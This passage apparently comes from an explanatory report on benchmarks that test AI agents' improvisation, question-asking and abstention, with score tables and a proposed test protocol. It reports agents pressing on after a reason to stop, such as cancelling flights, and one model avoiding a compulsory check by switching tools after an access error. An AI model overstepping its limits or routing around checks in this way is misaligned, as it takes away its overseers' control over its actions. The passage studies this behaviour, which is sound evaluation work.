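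The experts complained that many of the generated questions were too narrow, staying close to one paper or dataset. Model judges often missed this, but when Sinhahajari and colleagues had them score narrowness explicitly, their scores agreed with the experts' view. So a judge is probably more useful for answering specific questions ("does this need a tool the agent doesn't have?") than for rating creativity overall. According to earlier research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), models show another bias when they write reviews, concentrating on technical validity and focusing less on novelty than experts do.

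None of these agreement rates shows whether the judge correctly predicts what a proposed action would do. In an office test, a program can carry out the proposal in a copy of the system, so there is little reason to have a judge guess.

### When the best action is to stop or ask

Sometimes no new action is worth taking. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for help when they need it. Each of its 300 tasks, half in programming and half in database queries, has three to five gaps that the agent can't fill by searching or guessing. For example, one task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated person, who supplies the missing fact if the question is about one of the gaps.

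Asking about everything would be a nuisance, so the main score, Ask-F1, penalizes irrelevant questions as well as unfilled gaps. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that concern a real gap) and recall (the share of gaps that the agent's questions fill). An agent that asks 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, and fills four of five gaps (80%) scores 14.5%.

The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information supplied and then when it had to ask.

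| Model | Database: informed → had to ask | Ask-F1 | Programming: informed → had to ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% → 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% → 9.4% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% → 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% → 5.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% → 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% → 1.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% → 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% → 2.0% | 33.2% |

These results are from April 2026, and stronger models have come out since. The drop also exaggerates how poorly the models asked questions, because a task fails if any gap remains. Claude's recall on the database tasks was 61%, and an agent with that chance of filling each gap would fill all four in a typical task only about 14% of the time. Even so, no model found more than 37% of the gaps in the programming tasks.

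Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B with rewards for useful questions. The model got better at asking questions and at finishing the tasks, and training on database queries improved its questions on programming tasks too.

HiL-Bench tests agents' requests for facts, but an improvising agent often needs to ask for permission. If an agent asked whether it could use the print server, the simulated person would reply "irrelevant question", and the agent's precision would fall.

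A second test is closer to the problem of the blocked folder. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, such as a missing tool or a conflicting record. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other. A pair counts only if the agent gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't exceed 25%.

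Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, the best of 17 models, though each attempted every task only once. Gemini was right in 90.5% of the cases that called for action and 65.4% of those that called for restraint, compared with 76.5% and 79.0% for Opus. Models handled missing tools best, with an average of 67%, and conflicting evidence worst, with 28%. This suggests that agents would struggle with the read-only folder, where the hard part is finding out that the auditors had a reason for the freeze.

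Many agents continued after seeing a reason to stop. When that reason emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned it. Seven models cancelled a flight and only then noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided a compulsory check by using a different tool. ToolMaze might have rewarded that behavior, since it credited agents for switching tools even after an "Access Forbidden" error.

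Designers also have trouble making sure that a task is impossible. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran three models on each task, listed the tools that every successful run had used, and removed them. They then tested nine models, which first had to say whether the task was feasible. The rate at which models wrongly carried on ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B.

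People checked 283 of these tasks and confirmed that just over 94% were impossible. The rest are of more interest here, because a tool that three models all used may only be the obvious one, and an agent that found another way would lose credit for not stopping. Cheng and colleagues also report that some models gave correct answers without the removed tools, and suspect that the models had memorised the datasets. That is likely, but ruling out a workaround would require reading the runs.

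### A protocol for testing improvisation

No benchmark described so far measures proposing, choosing and holding back together. The following protocol would, and the sales report serves as the example.

1. Block the usual route. Run the reporting script before and after making the folder read-only, to confirm that it works and then fails. State the goal as the accountant being able to open the report, and have the grader check for that instead of a file in a particular place.
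2. Certify at least two other mechanisms, such as mailing the report and leaving it on the print server. A person should complete each one using only the agent's tools and permissions. With a single alternative, the test becomes a search for the designer's answer.
3. Accept unlisted solutions after expert review. Two experts, who don't know whether a person or an agent produced the solution, check that it works, that the rules allow it and that it did no damage elsewhere. If they accept it, they add it to the list and re-mark the earlier runs.
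4. Include unsolvable and forbidden cases. In an unsolvable version, no remaining tool can reach the accountant. In a forbidden version the print server works, but a notice in the folder explains that the auditors have frozen the figures. Someone should be available to answer requests for permission.
5. Run people under the same conditions, with the same tools and time. Match their memory too, which the MUTATE comparison did not.
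6. Log proposals as well as actions. After the block, the agent lists its options before choosing one. The testers then run every option, including the rejected ones, in fresh copies of the system.

The fourth step needs care because an agent that has merely given up can get credit for stopping. SafeActBench therefore requires the agent to investigate before stopping, which Claude Opus 5 did correctly in 63.4% of cases. The cases should also vary in when the reason to stop appears. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) separates tasks that are visibly impossible at the start from traps, where an input looks usable until the agent works with it. If an agent reaches the goal in a case that was supposed to be unsolvable, the experts should review its route before anyone marks it wrong.

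The sixth step is the most expensive, but it is the only one that shows whether an agent rejected a good idea. Asking for a list may make the agent more inventive, as the extra instructions in ReDNA may have done, so half of the runs should omit the request. People should list their options too. Park and colleagues didn't collect the students' reasoning because of the time and cost, so they couldn't compare the students' ideas with the agents'.

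Claims that a solution is new need the separate checks on training data and earlier publications.

### What the separate rates add up to

Here is an invented result from such a test. In 1,000 solvable tasks, the agent proposes a new mechanism in 60%, or 600. Half of those proposals work, which leaves 300. The rules permit 80% of the working ones, or 240, and the agent chooses 70% of these, or 168. Its rate of good improvisation is therefore

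0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.168, or 16.8%.

The table shows the total after an improvement in one rate while the others stay the same.

| Rate | Now | Total if it rises by 10 points | Total if it reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes a new mechanism | 60% | 19.6% | 28.0% |
| The proposal works | 50% | 20.2% | 33.6% |
| The working proposal is permitted | 80% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| The agent chooses it | 70% | 19.2% | 24.0% |

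A ten-point improvement raises the total most when it is made to the lowest rate, which here is the share of proposals that work. Even if an agent always chose correctly, the total would rise only to 24%, because the agent can't choose an option it never had.

In practice the rates affect each other. If a new prompt made the agent propose something in 80% of tasks but the extra ideas were poor, the share of ideas that work might fall to 37.5%. The total would then be 16.8% again, and without a log of proposals, the prompt would seem to have had no effect.

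A test that ignores whether actions are permitted would also give a misleading total. Of the 300 working proposals, 60 break a rule. If the agent chooses those as often as the others, it uses 42 of them, and its score is 21.0% when graded only on reaching the goal. If it learned not to use those 42, its score would fall to 16.8%, although its behaviour had improved.

Measuring the rates separately also makes the test more sensitive. Suppose a developer raises the share of proposals that work from 50% to 60%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. Using only the total, which rises from 16.8% to 20.2%, the developer would need about 2,100 tasks for each version of the agent. With a log of proposals, the developer would need about 640 tasks per version.
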